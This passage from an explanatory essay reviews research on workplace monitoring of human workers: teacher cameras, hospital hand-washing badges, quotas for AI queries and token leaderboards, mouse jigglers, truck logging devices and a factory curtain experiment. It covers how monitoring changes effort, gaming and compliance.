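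The extra attendance also led to more teaching, because once teachers had made the trip to school, teaching took little extra effort. When visitors arrived, the teachers present in camera schools were as likely to be teaching as those in comparison schools, and children received about 30% more days of instruction. After a year, children in camera schools scored 0.17 standard deviations higher on tests than those in comparison schools, a result Duflo and colleagues also report in the 2012 journal version. After four years, with the cameras still running, attendance was 72% in the camera schools and 61% in the others, a gap about half its earlier size.

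Duflo and colleagues used the pay rule to test whether the recording or the pay had changed the teachers' behaviour. A teacher who had attended only 5 days by the 21st of the month could not get past 10 days, and so could earn nothing more until the next month began. If the camera alone had been keeping teachers at work, attendance should not have changed when the new month started. But it jumped among teachers who had missed out on the bonus, and did not jump among those who had already qualified.

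The researchers then built a model of how teachers decide each day whether to go to work. When they set the bonus to zero, their best-fitting versions predicted about the same attendance as they observed in the comparison schools, which implies that daily recording had no effect of its own. Other versions of the model predicted the comparison group poorly, so this result depends on the choice of model. A third group of schools with cameras but no bonus would have been a better test, but the researchers say it was not feasible.

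The experiment fits the inequality pF ≥ g. Once a monitored teacher had worked 10 days, each further absence almost certainly cost 50 rupees. Comparison teachers risked a scolding or dismissal, but none was dismissed. They still came to school more than half the time, which suggests that many had their own reasons to teach.

### Why the averages and the field studies disagree

The restaurant and school studies each looked at conduct that a machine can detect fairly well, such as whether a drink has been moved to another bill or whether a teacher is at school. The meta-analyses mostly deal with performance across a whole task or job, where a monitor may catch only some of what matters. Siegel and colleagues left out studies of electronic monitoring of hand washing in hospitals because hand washing is a single, well-defined act. That was reasonable for a study of job performance, but it removed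 some of the cases where monitoring is most likely to work.

The field settings also had plenty of room for improvement. A school system where 44% of teachers are absent can gain a lot from simple enforcement, while a student putting pegs in a box is probably already trying. The two field studies are therefore poor guides to what a typical employer should expect, because they come from places with an obvious problem that the monitor was built to fix.

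Another likely difference is whether monitoring had consequences. Teachers' pay depended on the cameras, and servers knew that their manager now had a report with their name on it. In many laboratory studies, the results had no consequences for participants. The meta-analyses can't properly test this explanation because there was no research on how monitoring combines with performance pay. Their one related finding, that targets did not improve performance, is some evidence against it, but a target is not the same as a reward or a penalty.

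Monitoring that someone acts on may also work better than monitoring that only collects data. *Electronic Performance Monitoring and Employee Job Performance* describes a long-running data set in which call quality was better when less time passed between an employee's assessments. This is again a correlation, though, and well-run call centres may both assess their staff more often and get better calls.

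Correlations can also hide a real gain. Suppose an insurer's weaker offices handle 46 calls per person a day and its stronger ones 50. It installs monitoring only in the weaker offices, and their figure rises to 50. A researcher who then surveys all the offices will find no relation between monitoring and performance, even though monitoring raised output by four calls per person a day. The staggered rollout in restaurants and the lottery among schools avoid this problem. But this problem can't fully explain the near-zero average, because most of the performance samples came from laboratory experiments, which also avoid it, and their average was about zero too.

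Neither of the two field studies measured stress. Teachers told Seva Mandir that they accepted the principle of the cameras, but many disliked the rigid rules, under which a day of 4 hours and 55 minutes did not count. Servers gave no such feedback. If a restaurant had less theft, higher sales and more anxious staff, its sales records would show only the first two.

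## What happens when monitoring ends or weakens?

The Rajasthan cameras and the restaurant theft reports continued throughout their studies, so those studies can't show what teachers or servers would have done once nobody was checking. The best evidence on that question comes from American hospitals that gave staff electronic badges to get them to clean their hands, because some of those hospitals later stopped using the badges.

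### Badges on hospital staff

Health workers often clean their hands fewer than half the times guidelines call for it, even though dirty hands spread infections that kill patients. Part of the problem is how often they need to. UCLA Anderson Review's *Hospital Hand-Washing* cites an estimate that a nurse may need to clean their hands up to 100 times in a 12-hour shift.

Staats, Dai and colleagues, in *Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring* (2017), studied 71 units in 42 hospitals that used a tracking system from Proventix. More than 5,200 nurses and other caregivers wore radio badges. Readers in the rooms and at the soap and sanitiser dispensers recorded when a caregiver came in and whether they used a dispenser. Managers received compliance rates for each caregiver and for the unit. The system used no AI, since it only had to match a badge to a dispenser.

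The units switched the badges on at different times over three years, so the researchers could compare units that had started using them with units that had not yet done so. Their data came from Proventix and covered about 20 million occasions for hand-washing between February 2010 and August 2013. They did not visit the hospitals.

Hand-washing jumped as soon as the badges went live, while staff without badges showed no change. It rose until about the twentieth month and then declined. After three years it had fallen back to its first-month level, still well above the level before the badges. UCLA Anderson Review reports the researchers' estimate that the gain would take ten years to disappear, but this projects a trend far beyond three and a half years of data. The third-year figures also come only from units that started early, because later ones had not been running long enough. The decline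 may therefore be less typical of Proventix's later customers.

Results varied widely around the average. RFID Journal's *Researchers Say RFID-Related Process Improvements Require Managerial Commitment* (2016) reports gains at 55 of the 71 sites, the largest being 180%. Units where staff already washed their hands more often gained more from the badges.

According to RFID Journal, 12 units in nine hospitals stopped using the badges that tracked each staff member's hand-washing, typically after a year, when budgets tended to run out. A 2015 conference abstract by Staats and colleagues puts the number at nine units. Some hospitals left the counters on the dispensers running, so the researchers could measure hand-washing after individual tracking ended. It fell below its level before the badges were introduced.

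The size of the fall in hand cleaning is less certain because UCLA Anderson Review reports dispenser use, while RFID Journal reports the share of occasions on which staff cleaned their hands.

| | Dispenser uses per bed per day | Share of occasions |
|---|---|---|
| All units, before badges | 28.4 | about 40% |
| All units, with badges | 46 at launch | about 55% on average |
| Units that stopped, before badges | 35 | about 46% |
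| Units that stopped, after removal | 28.4 | about 44% |

Units that stopped monitoring ended up about 19% below their starting level on the first measure and about 4% below it on the second. The smaller fall is safer to rely on because 28.4 appears twice in the first column, for different groups at different times, which may be a coincidence or an error. Both measures show that the gains disappeared, and this finding is firmer than the size of the fall.

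### Why did it fall below the starting level?

The researchers' preferred explanation is crowding out, in which staff who had washed their hands for their patients' sake came to do it because managers were checking, and had neither reason once the checking stopped. Hengchen Dai, one of the researchers, acknowledged that this goes beyond the evidence. "We do not have the data to get into the underlying psychology," she said in Washington University in St. Louis' *What studying hand-washing is teaching about compliance*.

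Several other explanations fit the same figures. Ending the programme may have sent a message. When a hospital buys badges, staff learn that hand-washing matters to management, and when it stops paying for them a year later, staff may conclude that it no longer does. On this account, the damage came from the cancellation rather than the monitoring. Staats stressed committed leadership when he spoke to RFID Journal, but the researchers had no data on how any hospital managed its system.

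Lack of money could also have affected hand-washing directly. A unit that can't afford its badges may be short of nurses too, and busy or tired nurses wash their hands less. In another study of 35 hospitals, the same four researchers found that caregivers cleaned their hands on 43% of occasions at the start of a 12-hour shift and 35% at the end. In the units that gave up badges, the rate fell only two percentage points below its starting level, so a modest increase in workload might explain all of that fall.

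The starting level may also have been too high. It came from a few weeks of dispenser counts just before the badges went live, when new equipment was on the walls and staff may have known that tracking was about to begin. If they were already washing their hands a little more than usual, a return to normal would look like a fall below normal.

One result seems to count against crowding out, the idea that badges replace people's own reasons for washing their hands. If that were happening, units with the most conscientious staff should have had the most to lose, yet those units gained the most. The result isn't conclusive, because the loss might stay hidden while the badges are in use. To settle the question, a researcher would have to randomly choose which units stop using badges, and ask staff before, during and after monitoring why they wash their hands.

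### Observers who come and go

Hospitals also check hand-washing the old-fashioned way, by sending someone with a clipboard. In these studies monitoring stops every time the observer leaves.

Rahe, Exner and Kruse (2026), in *Validity of hand antisepsis adherence observations*, measured hand sanitizer use during and after observation in a German intensive care unit with eight two-bed rooms. Wi-Fi dispensers, again without AI, counted every use in every room for six weeks but did not identify users. On ten mornings, a student sat openly in two of the rooms and recorded whether staff followed hand hygiene rules. Between 7 and 8 a.m., staff used the dispensers 2.56 times per patient on those mornings, compared with 1.37 times in the same rooms on other days. Use returned to its usual level as soon as the observer left.

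The student recorded 70% adherence. Rahe and colleagues reduce that rate by 24% to estimate that about 53% would have complied without an observer. Their counts for the full morning session, 3.9 uses per patient per hour with the observer and 2.6 without, imply a reduction of a third, which would put the true figure nearer 47%. Staff mostly followed the rules when observed, and the unit had just had extra training and feedback on its results, so ignorance of the rules is an unlikely explanation for the lower rate without an observer.

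Other hospitals show gaps of a similar size. *Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation* compared 3,047 matched pairs of occasions in a teaching hospital and found 78% compliance with open observers and 55% with covert ones. (The Hawthorne effect is the change in people's behaviour when they know someone is studying them.) In *Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance*, electronic counters in a São Paulo intensive care unit recorded 40.3% compliance with no human observer present and between 64.7% and 70.6% with one. Vaisman, Bannerman and Matelski (2020), in *Out of sight, out of mind*, also concluded that an auditor's effect on hand-washing lasts only a limited time.

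This is brittle compliance on the scale of minutes. Unlike in the badge result, hand-washing in the German unit returned to its usual level instead of falling below it. A visit of two and a half hours may be too short to change why staff wash their hands. It may also matter that the visits were part of a long-running hygiene programme that continued after the observer left.

### Checks that grow weaker

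A monitoring system can lose its effect on behavior while it is still running. Workers may come to believe that it misses more than it used to, or the people in charge may stop acting on what it finds.

Nagin, Rebitzer, Sanders and Taylor tested the first possibility with an American telemarketing company, in a 2002 working paper later published in the American Economic Review. The company's 768 callers asked people to donate to a nonprofit organisation and earned a bonus for exceeding a pledge target. This gave them a reason to invent pledges, so managers phoned a fraction of the donors to confirm their pledges and deducted any "bad calls" from the caller's total. People made these callbacks, without AI. During the study, the company secretly withheld some bad calls from its reports to employees, so that checking seemed laxer than it was.

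According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rational Cheaters vs. Intrinsic Motivators*, cheating rose when checks seemed weaker, as the compliance inequality predicts. Only the apparent chance of detection changed. Nobody removed a device or announced a new policy, so callers had no obvious reason to feel more or less trusted. The extra cheating therefore looks like a response to weaker deterrence.

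But a substantial number of callers did not cheat more, and these people look like cooperators. The researchers also surveyed callers about the company, with statements such as "The company cares about me", and received 156 replies. Callers whose attitude was below the median had 79% more bad calls than the rest. That fits the idea that goodwill keeps people honest, but only about a fifth of the workforce replied, and callers who padded their pledges may think badly of the employer to justify it. Some unconfirmed pledges are also honest, because donors can change their minds.

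*Putting a Band-Aid on a corpse* (Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster, 2008) evaluated a scheme to get government nurses to turn up at rural health centres in Udaipur, a district of Rajasthan, India. A non-governmental organisation recorded the nurses' attendance with time stamps, and the government was to punish the worst absentees. Like the teachers' cameras, this was simple recording without AI. The scheme worked extremely well at first, but the people running it later weakened it.

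A few months into an attendance monitoring scheme for nurses in Udaipur, India, the local health administration began to let them claim more and more "exempt days", on which absence did not count. Eighteen months after it began, the scheme had no effect. The records still existed, but an absence no longer led to a penalty. J-PAL's *Incentives for Nurses in the Public Health Care System in Udaipur, India* concludes that supervisors quickly undermine such schemes if they have any discretion over how to apply them.

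The teachers' scheme lasted because Seva Mandir both ran the schools and calculated pay from the photographs by a fixed rule. The nurses' scheme depended on officials who, J-PAL reports, gave low priority to getting nurses to work. Discretion allowed the health administration to excuse more and more absences, though the same kind of discretion could have spared a Domino's driver an unfair write-up.

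The scheme also didn't attract more patients, even while more nurses were coming to work. Centres averaged fewer than one patient at any given time, down from two or three a couple of years earlier. Even perfect enforcement might have left nurses with little to do.

### Removing checks on purpose

In the hospitals, the money ran out. A German bakery chain took checks away deliberately, and its business improved.

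*Is This Really Kneaded?* (Friebel, Heinz and colleagues, 2025) studied a chain of 145 stores where staff filled in many checklists, without AI. Workers said the checklists took more than five hours of their week, and store managers said more than eight. The study listed 22 of them and asked staff how long they took and how much they helped. Two stood out as slow and not very useful, and the firm was willing to drop them. The "operational checklist" required employees to sign every day that they had, for example, handled the doughnuts correctly, made eye contact and smiled. The "daily protocol" recorded cash in the tills, sold-out items, computer problems and messages for the next shift. Head office rarely looked at the completed forms, although it could dismiss staff for falsifying them.

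From April 2021, the firm dropped both lists in a randomly chosen half of its stores and kept them in the rest for about ten months. Sales in the stores without the lists rose by 2.7% relative to the others. Food waste and theft did not rise, contrary to some executives' fears, and undercover shoppers gave both groups of stores similar scores. Staff surveys showed more trust and commitment, and far fewer store managers quit. However, unskilled workers became more likely to leave, perhaps because they had relied on the structure.

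Before the lottery, the researchers asked the 15 regional managers to predict, for each store, whether dropping the lists would help. The managers expected it to help in about half of the stores. Sales rose by 5% in those stores and did not change in the others, so the managers evidently knew something that the firm's uniform policy did not reflect. Friebel and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate for all stores together is rather noisy, while the one for the stores the managers picked is more precise.

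They explain the result by comparing the losses a checklist prevents with the cost of filling it in and any damage to goodwill. Suppose a store has a one-in-ten chance each week of a problem that costs €400, and the list catches half of these problems. It then saves €20 a week on average. If it takes up €15 of paid time and causes another €15 of damage through resentment, the store gains €10 a week by dropping it. If the same problem cost €4,000, the list would save €200 a week and be well worth keeping despite the resentment. Surgeons and pilots use checklists to prevent costly mistakes like this. Dirty hands in an intensive care unit probably belong in the same category, unlike a forgotten smile.

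The extra time seems to have mattered less than the goodwill, because sales rose by similar amounts in busy and quiet hours. But the firm's chief operating officer also sent the stores a message saying "we trust you" to carry on doing the essential things properly, and the experiment can't separate the effect of that message from the effect of losing the lists. Monitoring also continued in other forms. Undercover shoppers still came roughly once a month, managers were still on the premises, and most of the other checklists remained. The experiment therefore shows that staff kept up their standards without two of their checks, but not that they would have done so without any.

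When the experiment ended, the firm abolished the operational checklist everywhere and brought back the daily protocol, which some workers had found useful for handing over to the next shift.

### Does an explanation help?

The bakery explained its decision, but there are no reports that the hospitals that ran out of money did. *The Effects of Digital Surveillance and Managerial Clarity on Performance* (Kala and Lyons, 2025) suggests that an explanation could matter a good deal. In this experiment with remote workers, Kala and Lyons randomised both the use of surveillance software and the reason workers heard for it. They call the practice digital surveillance, not AI.

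Clark's *Digital Monitoring is No Substitute for Engaged Management for Remote Work Success* describes a study in which researchers hired 434 freelancers through the online marketplace Upwork, tracked them with monitoring software and sorted them into low and high performers. Managers told all the low performers to improve. One group had to keep the software on and was told this was because of their results, a second had to keep it on without being told of any link to their results, and a third could switch it off. High performers were all told that they had done well. One group could stop using the software and was told their good work was the reason, a second could stop without being told this, and a third had to keep using it.

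On average, surveillance had no significant effect on output, in line with the meta-analyses. But low performers who had to keep the software without an explanation produced about 17% less than those who could switch it off. High performers who could drop it without an explanation produced 17% less than those who stayed under surveillance.

The second result is more surprising, because if people simply slacked off when nobody was tracking them, high performers who lost the software should have slowed down whatever their manager said. Kala and Lyons attribute the drop to the missing explanation. Workers who aren't told why a check was removed may assume their work no longer matters, as nurses may have when their badges disappeared. Losing the software wasn't much of a reward either, since high performers reported no greater job satisfaction and said they would rather have more money.

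The 17% figure is probably imprecise, because six groups drawn from 434 people would average about 72 each. The result may also apply less to nurses or bakers, who have more of a relationship with their manager than freelancers on a short online job do. Still, the experiment shows that the same software, on the same task, can reduce output or leave it unchanged depending on what a manager says.

### A fine for late parents

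A well-known experiment on penalties followed a similar pattern to the hospital result. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where some parents regularly collected their children late and a teacher had to stay behind. After four weeks of counting late arrivals, six of the centres introduced a small fine for parents who were at least ten minutes late. Lateness roughly doubled. The centres dropped the fine from the seventeenth week, but parents kept arriving late at the higher rate.

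Gneezy and Rustichini suggested that the fine turned the teacher's extra time into something parents could buy. Parents who had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting could now feel that they had paid for the time, and the guilt did not return when the fine was removed.

The day-care experiment is only a parallel to the badges, because monitoring did not change. Teachers knew which parents were late before, during and after the fine. The centres changed only the penalty, which was small, and a fine ten times as large might well have brought parents in on time. Parents are also customers, while nurses are employees, who find it harder to treat breaking a rule as something to pay for. The experiment does show that removing a control need not restore the earlier behaviour. That makes the lasting fall in compliance at the hospitals more believable, but it doesn't show that the fall happened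 for the same reason.

### Habits

None of these studies found a new habit that lasted after monitoring ended, although people who install monitors often hope that staff will keep doing the right thing without supervision.

A year of reminders should have been more likely to build a habit in the hospitals than anywhere else, because hand-washing is a short action, done the same way each time, with an obvious cue, the door of a patient's room. A nurse who works three 12-hour shifts a week could meet that cue more than 14,000 times in a year, and most of the units that gave up badges had used them for about a year. Units that stopped after two or three years might have done better, but by then compliance in the average unit was already falling while staff still wore the badges.

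The people who behaved well without checks were probably already inclined to do so. Nagin and his colleagues found that some callers stayed honest when cheating looked safe, but nothing suggests that earlier callbacks had made them honest. The bakery staff kept their standards after the checklists were removed. Years of signing checklists that included smiling could have taught them to smile, but there are no figures from before the checklists to test this. The regional managers' forecasts point to a different explanation. In many of the stores where they expected the removal to work, their reason was that there were few problems to begin with.

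An employer who relies on monitoring should therefore plan to keep it running, and to keep someone acting on its results, for as long as the conduct matters. If the monitoring has to end, the evidence from the bakeries and the freelancers favours telling people why. No one has yet switched off a long-running system in randomly chosen workplaces, with and without an explanation, and then tracked what people did for a year.

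## Do people satisfy the measure and miss its purpose?

The word "gaming" tends to cover three different things that people do when a monitor records only part of what an organisation wants. Some people fake a signal by producing whatever the monitor counts without doing the work it stands for, which makes the record false. Some shift effort, doing more of what the monitor records and less of something it misses, so the record is accurate but the job may still get worse. Others find a better way to do the job than the official one and hide it from anyone who might object. This third behaviour isn't really gaming, because it serves the purpose of the rule it breaks.

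### A quota for AI queries

Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Less Is More*, studied a large medical-device firm in China that had built an AI assistant to search its technical documents, customer records and regulatory files. A salesperson could use it to prepare a pitch for a hospital visit in about 10 minutes instead of 40 to 60. The firm opened the assistant to about 5,000 non-production employees in March 2025, but only 14.8% had tried it by the end of the month. The chief executive's office then ordered all of them to send at least 200 queries a month. Employees got a warning the first time they missed the target, and those who kept missing it faced a fine of 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay.

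The firm monitored employees' use of AI with a simple counter that showed each of them a running total of their queries for the month. It penalised low counts regardless of what the queries said, so a pointless query counted as much as a useful one.

Among employees who used the assistant at all in a given month, 12% sent exactly the target of 200 queries and only 5% sent more than 220. Someone who uses a tool only when it helps would have no reason to stop at exactly 200. Many also waited until the end of the month to send their queries. Each working day in the first half of the month accounted for about 3% of queries, while the last few accounted for 7 to 8% each.

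The researchers also had the full text of every query, and used a language model to judge whether each one had anything to do with the employee's work. The model's labels agreed closely with those of three people who sorted a sample of 1,000. Under the 200 target, 31% of queries were off-task or exact repeats of a query the same person had made that month. The true share of filler may be higher, because this method misses reworded repeats and sensible questions whose answers the employee ignored.

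The mandate also achieved some of what the firm wanted. The share of employees who had used the assistant at least once reached 46% by the end of April and 59% by the end of June. The firm imposed the mandate everywhere at once, so there is no comparison group, but such a sharp jump after a slow first month is hard to attribute to anything else. Still, after three months of warnings and fines, about four in ten employees had never sent a query.

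### What happened when the firm halved the quota

Branches complained that 200 queries took too much time, and in July headquarters cut the target to 100 without looking at what people had been asking. It announced the change in a memo instead of a formal notice. Some branches treated the memo as binding and others waited for confirmation. Of the 42 branches in the analysis, 19 switched in July, eight more switched by December, and 15 kept enforcing the old target for the rest of the year.

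This confusion made a staggered rollout analysis possible, with the branches still enforcing 200 as the comparison group. The estimates in the table are averages that include people who sent no queries.

| Effect of cutting the target from 200 to 100 | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All queries per employee per month | −28.7 | −42.9 to −16.9 |
| Repeated or off-task queries | −26.0 | −33.1 to −19.0 |
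| Work-related queries, not repeated | −2.7 | −14.2 to 7.5 |
| Monthly sales per salesperson | about +7% | 1% to 14% |

When the target was 200 queries, less than a third of all queries were filler unrelated to people's work, but filler made up about 90% of the queries that disappeared when the target dropped to 100. The higher target had therefore mostly added filler. People still aimed for the lower target, and 11% of active users sent exactly 100 queries. But a quarter went more than 10% over it, compared with only 5% under the higher target.

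The average number of work-related queries changed little because two groups of employees moved in opposite directions. Those who had sent between 180 and 220 queries in at least one month under the old target sent about 39 fewer filler queries a month after the cut, but also about 20 fewer work-related ones. Everyone else sent about 13 fewer filler queries and 14 more work-related ones. The higher quota may therefore have led the people who followed it most closely to send some work-related queries they otherwise wouldn't have. Gong and colleagues can't tell how useful those queries were, because they don't know whether anyone acted on the answers.

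The rise in sales is harder to explain. In the same data, each extra filler query in a month was associated with about 0.025% lower sales. Salespeople sent about 28 fewer of these queries after the cut, which would imply a gain of roughly 0.7%, a tenth of the estimated effect. The time saved also looks too small to explain the rise, since even at two minutes per query it would come to only about an hour a month. The rush to fill the quota may have come when salespeople would normally be closing deals, or they may have resented the quota and worked better without it. The researchers say they can't separate the possible explanations. The interval in the table also includes much smaller effects, and the sales figures come from only eight branches.

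Nobody assigned the branches at random either. Before the cut, staff in branches that later switched averaged 88 queries a month, against 67 in branches that never did, although a gap of that size could easily arise by chance among 42 branches. Sales and queries had followed similar paths in both groups until the switch. That is reassuring, but a manager who promptly spared staff a tedious chore may also have been helping them in other ways at the time. The comparison also shows only the effect of relaxing a quota, not whether 100 is the right number or whether the firm would have done better with no quota once people had tried the assistant.

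### Leaderboards for AI use

American technology firms seem to have had the same problem, though the evidence is thinner. Companies pay for AI by the token, a small piece of text that a model reads or writes, and in early 2026 some executives treated heavy token use as a sign of a good employee. Staff called running up their token counts "tokenmaxxing". *Workplaces look for cheaper AI as ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades as a corporate fad* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Meta had an internal competition that rewarded token use, and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said something was wrong if an engineer paid $500,000 wasn't using $250,000 worth of tokens.

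Amazon employees built a leaderboard called KiroRank that ranked colleagues by their AI use. Some staff set AI agents to work on pointless tasks to climb it, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks*. Several employees told 404 Media that they had cheated on purpose. One did so after hearing in a performance review that they weren't using AI enough, and described automating the prompts as "the most fun I've had at work", as quoted in Tech Newsday's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard*. Amazon closed KiroRank on 29 May 2026. It told Fortune (2026) that the leaderboard was only a beta version that some employees used, and a spokesperson said the company never meant it to encourage AI use for its own sake.

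These accounts come from a few anonymous people, so they show that faking happened but not how common it was. They also differ from the Chinese case in who bore the burden. Filling a quota by hand takes the employee's own time, which limits how much filler anyone will produce, but an agent can generate filler all night at the employer's expense.

Employers first reacted by limiting use. Constantin (2026) writes in *Tokenminimizing* that by June, AT&T had begun restricting some employees' access to a coding assistant, and Meta was reportedly reining in staff spending. A cap stops the waste of money, but it relies on the same count as the leaderboard, and that count is no better at distinguishing useful tasks from pointless ones, so an engineer close to the limit might drop either.

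Amazon's newer guidance to its software engineers calls token counts, adoption rates and the volume of code changes "deeply flawed" as measures of performance on their own, as Tech Times UK's *Amazon Warns Engineers Against 'Tokenmaxxing' as AI Usage Targets Risk Backfiring* (2026) reported in late October. If an engineer's work doesn't benefit from current AI tools, the guidance treats that as "a finding, not a failing". Managers may still look at usage, but they should check whether teams that use a lot of AI are delivering more. This is close to the advice that follows from Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model, to attach weak incentives to a measure that captures little of the job. Whether engineers believe the guidance will depend on what their managers say in performance reviews.

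### Mouse movers and key jamming

Office monitoring software often treats mouse or keyboard activity as a sign that someone is working, which requires no AI to detect. According to The Star's *Mouse shakers, power naps* (2024), people can fool this software by weighing down a key so that a document fills with one repeated letter, or by using a "mouse jiggler", a device that moves the cursor at random and sells for as little as US$11.

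Some employers have dismissed people for faking computer activity. In 2024 the American bank Wells Fargo let staff go after investigating the "simulation of keyboard activity", a phrase that Gizmodo found in a filing with the financial industry's regulator. In Britain, Greater Manchester Police's *Misconduct investigation into 26 staff and officers following anti-corruption investigation* (2025) reports that 26 officers, staff and contractors faced formal investigations after an anti-corruption unit searched police devices for abnormal keystrokes. According to hearing evidence reported by the BBC and quoted in Slashdot's *A UK Police Force Suspends Working From Home*, one detective made his computer look busy 38 times over 12 days. For long periods the only activity was single keystrokes, including about 30 presses of the letter H.

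Crude fakes like this are easy to catch because nobody types that way, but catching them doesn't make keystrokes a good measure of work. A detective who spends an hour on the phone with a witness types almost nothing and looks idle, while one who retypes an old report looks busy. Some people who buy a jiggler are avoiding work, and others may be protecting useful work that the software doesn't record. The second group is more like employees who hide a good method than employees who hide a nap, but the logs would look the same for both groups of jiggler users.

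The BBC's *Police home working ban amid 'key jamming' probe* reported that the force suspended home working, a response that went well beyond the 26 suspects. They make up about 0.2% of the force's 12,677 employees, a headcount reported by Slashdot, though others may have faked activity without being noticed.

### Truck drivers against the clock

Faking becomes harder when a sensor records the conduct itself, but people may then shift their effort. The best-known example is a rule for American truck drivers, whose driving hours are limited by federal law because tired drivers are dangerous. For years, many used paper logbooks that they could easily falsify. From 18 December 2017, the government required nearly all of them to use an electronic logging device, which records working hours without needing AI and is much harder to manipulate. Inspectors began strict enforcement on 1 April 2018.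 The Department of Transportation had predicted that the rule would prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year, according to a summary from the University of Arkansas.

Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021), in *Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring*, compared small trucking firms with a few very large ones, for which the mandate changed little because they had installed the devices years earlier. They used data from January 2017 to 1 September 2018, covering about four million roadside inspections and every crash serious enough for federal records.

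The electronic logging mandate reduced the hours violations that the devices record. Independent owner-operators, who usually drive their own single truck, had an intentional hours violation in 10.6% of inspections before the mandate, 8.0% during the light enforcement that followed and 6.0% under strict enforcement. In MHL News' *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*, the researchers report these figures and suggest that violations levelled off instead of vanishing because inspections are rare. Using large firms as a comparison, they estimated that hours violations fell by 43% among single-truck carriers.

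But unsafe driving, such as speeding, tailgating and frequent lane changes, rose by 26% among the same carriers. Most of these drivers earn more when they cover more miles. A driver who used to cover 600 miles in 12 hours, leaving the twelfth hour out of the logbook, averaged 50 miles an hour. If the device holds the driver to the legal limit of 11 hours, the same trip requires an average of about 55. Scott and colleagues call this offence displacement, a term from criminology for switching to another offence when one becomes riskier. Drivers could respond this way just to keep earning what they earned before, even if they don't resent the device.

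The evidence on unsafe driving comes from violations recorded by officers, who might have become stricter over the same period. Stricter enforcement would have affected large carriers too, but their weekly violations rose by only 6.5% from 2017 to 2018, compared with 43.4% for owner-operators. The smaller estimate of 26% is more reliable than these figures, which don't adjust for other changes.

### Did crashes rise?

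Accounts of this study disagree about whether accidents increased. Heavy Duty Trucking's *ELD Adoption Fails to Reduce Truck Accidents, Study Says* (2019) reported that the devices had made no measurable difference. In 2022, Overdrive's *Study* said in its headline that accidents had increased, and Lockridge's *ELD Mandate* put the increase at 11.6% for owner-operators and 9% for firms with two to 20 trucks.

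The researchers' conclusion hardly changed between 2019 and 2021. *Did the Electronic Logging Device Mandate Reduce Accidents?* (Scott, Balthrop and Miller, 2019) reported that crash counts for small carriers did not fall relative to large ones "and may have increased", and the 2021 article repeated this almost word for word. The 11.6% figure was already in their trade-press article, which also ran in EHS Today as *Has Technology Made Highways Any Safer?* (2019). It is the raw change in weekly crashes between 2017 and the same months of 2018, when there may also have been more freight and more small firms on the road. After accounting for freight volumes, the number of registered carriers and the number of inspections, the researchers still found no improvement for small carriers relative to large ones, and only some evidence of a rise.

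Crashes therefore did not fall and may have risen. This finding covers less than nine months under the mandate, and drivers and their customers may have adjusted later. Balthrop told Lockridge that crashes are a difficult measure because they also depend on roads, congestion and other drivers. Some critics wanted the study to look only at crashes caused by fatigue, but he said these are hard to measure. Counting only those crashes would also leave out any caused by a driver hurrying to finish before the clock ran out.

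Steve Bryan, chief executive of the data firm Vigillo, disputed the speeding result, telling the trucking magazine CCJ that speeding violations across the industry had fallen dramatically. He compared the eight months before strict enforcement with the eight months after it, but the mandate had already been in force for more than three months of his "before" period, and he had no comparison group. He also looked only at speeding across the whole industry, while the study found that several kinds of unsafe driving increased most among small firms.

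Both findings could be right. Bryan thinks drivers slowed down because many firms bought tracking systems along with the logging devices, and these systems show a truck's speed to its head office. Owner-operators have no head office, so for them only the monitoring of hours had changed. If this is correct, adding a second sensor can curb some of the misconduct that shifted to unmonitored parts of the job, as long as somebody looks at the results and the neglected part is as easy to measure as speed.

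### Late coins

Truck drivers had a financial reason to hurry, so their behaviour is weak evidence on whether monitoring also makes people less willing to do a job well. Belot and Schröder tested this in *The Spillover Effects of Monitoring*, a 2016 field experiment. They hired students to identify euro coins, and checked some students' work and penalised their mistakes. They also recorded whether students were punctual and whether they stole any coins, neither of which carried a penalty. The monitoring did not involve AI.

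Checking students' work improved its quality only when the penalties were harsh, but it made students considerably less punctual whether the penalties were harsh or mild. About 10% of students stole, with or without checking.

Lateness also rose under mild penalties, where the quality of the work did not improve, which suggests that students were not late only because they were taking more care over the coins. Belot and Schröder therefore think that students were retaliating against an employer who seemed to distrust them. The theft result fits this explanation less well, although a student who feels slighted may be willing to be late but not to steal, which is more serious.

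An employer would need a different remedy in each case. Belot and Schröder's students might have responded to a friendlier explanation or to lighter checks. Neither would change much for a truck driver who has an hour less to make a fixed delivery. The driver needs a more realistic schedule, or pay that depends less on miles. Scott and colleagues suggest more flexible rules on drivers' hours, partly because small firms lose working time waiting for customers to load and unload their trucks.

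### Curtains in a phone factory

In the cases so far, the employer would have been better off if people had served the rule's purpose. Bernstein's 2012 study, *The Transparency Paradox*, describes workers who were already serving that purpose but hid it. He placed observers among the workers at a very large mobile phone factory in China, where managers could see down the production lines. People did the monitoring, without AI.

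Workers had found faster ways to assemble the phones than the official method, and they shared these with each other. When a manager came near, they went back to the official method, because explaining an improvement took time and could lead to trouble. A manager walking the floor would have seen everyone following the rules, with no way of knowing that this was reducing the factory's output.

To test what would happen if managers could see less, Bernstein then hung curtains around a few of the lines. Workers could still see each other, but people passing could not see them. Output on those lines rose by about 10 to 15% and stayed higher. The factory still counted the phones each line produced, so the curtains hid how people worked but not how much they made.

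The hidden methods may not explain the whole gain. Behind the curtains, workers also had fewer distractions and could solve problems as a group, and they may have taken the curtains as a sign of trust, much like the German bakery staff whose head office dropped their checklists. The experiment covered only a few lines in one factory, but it shows that a record of perfect rule-following can hide a loss. In this case, closer observation would have made the loss larger. It would also have kept the better methods from spreading, because managers can't teach other lines a technique they have never seen.

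Privacy helped here because the factory could count good phones at the end of the line. The same curtain could hide a shortcut that does its damage later. If a worker skipped a battery check that catches one dangerous fault in 10,000, the line would look faster that week, and the factory might not discover the problem until customers' phones overheated.

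## Does monitoring weaken people's own reasons to do good work?

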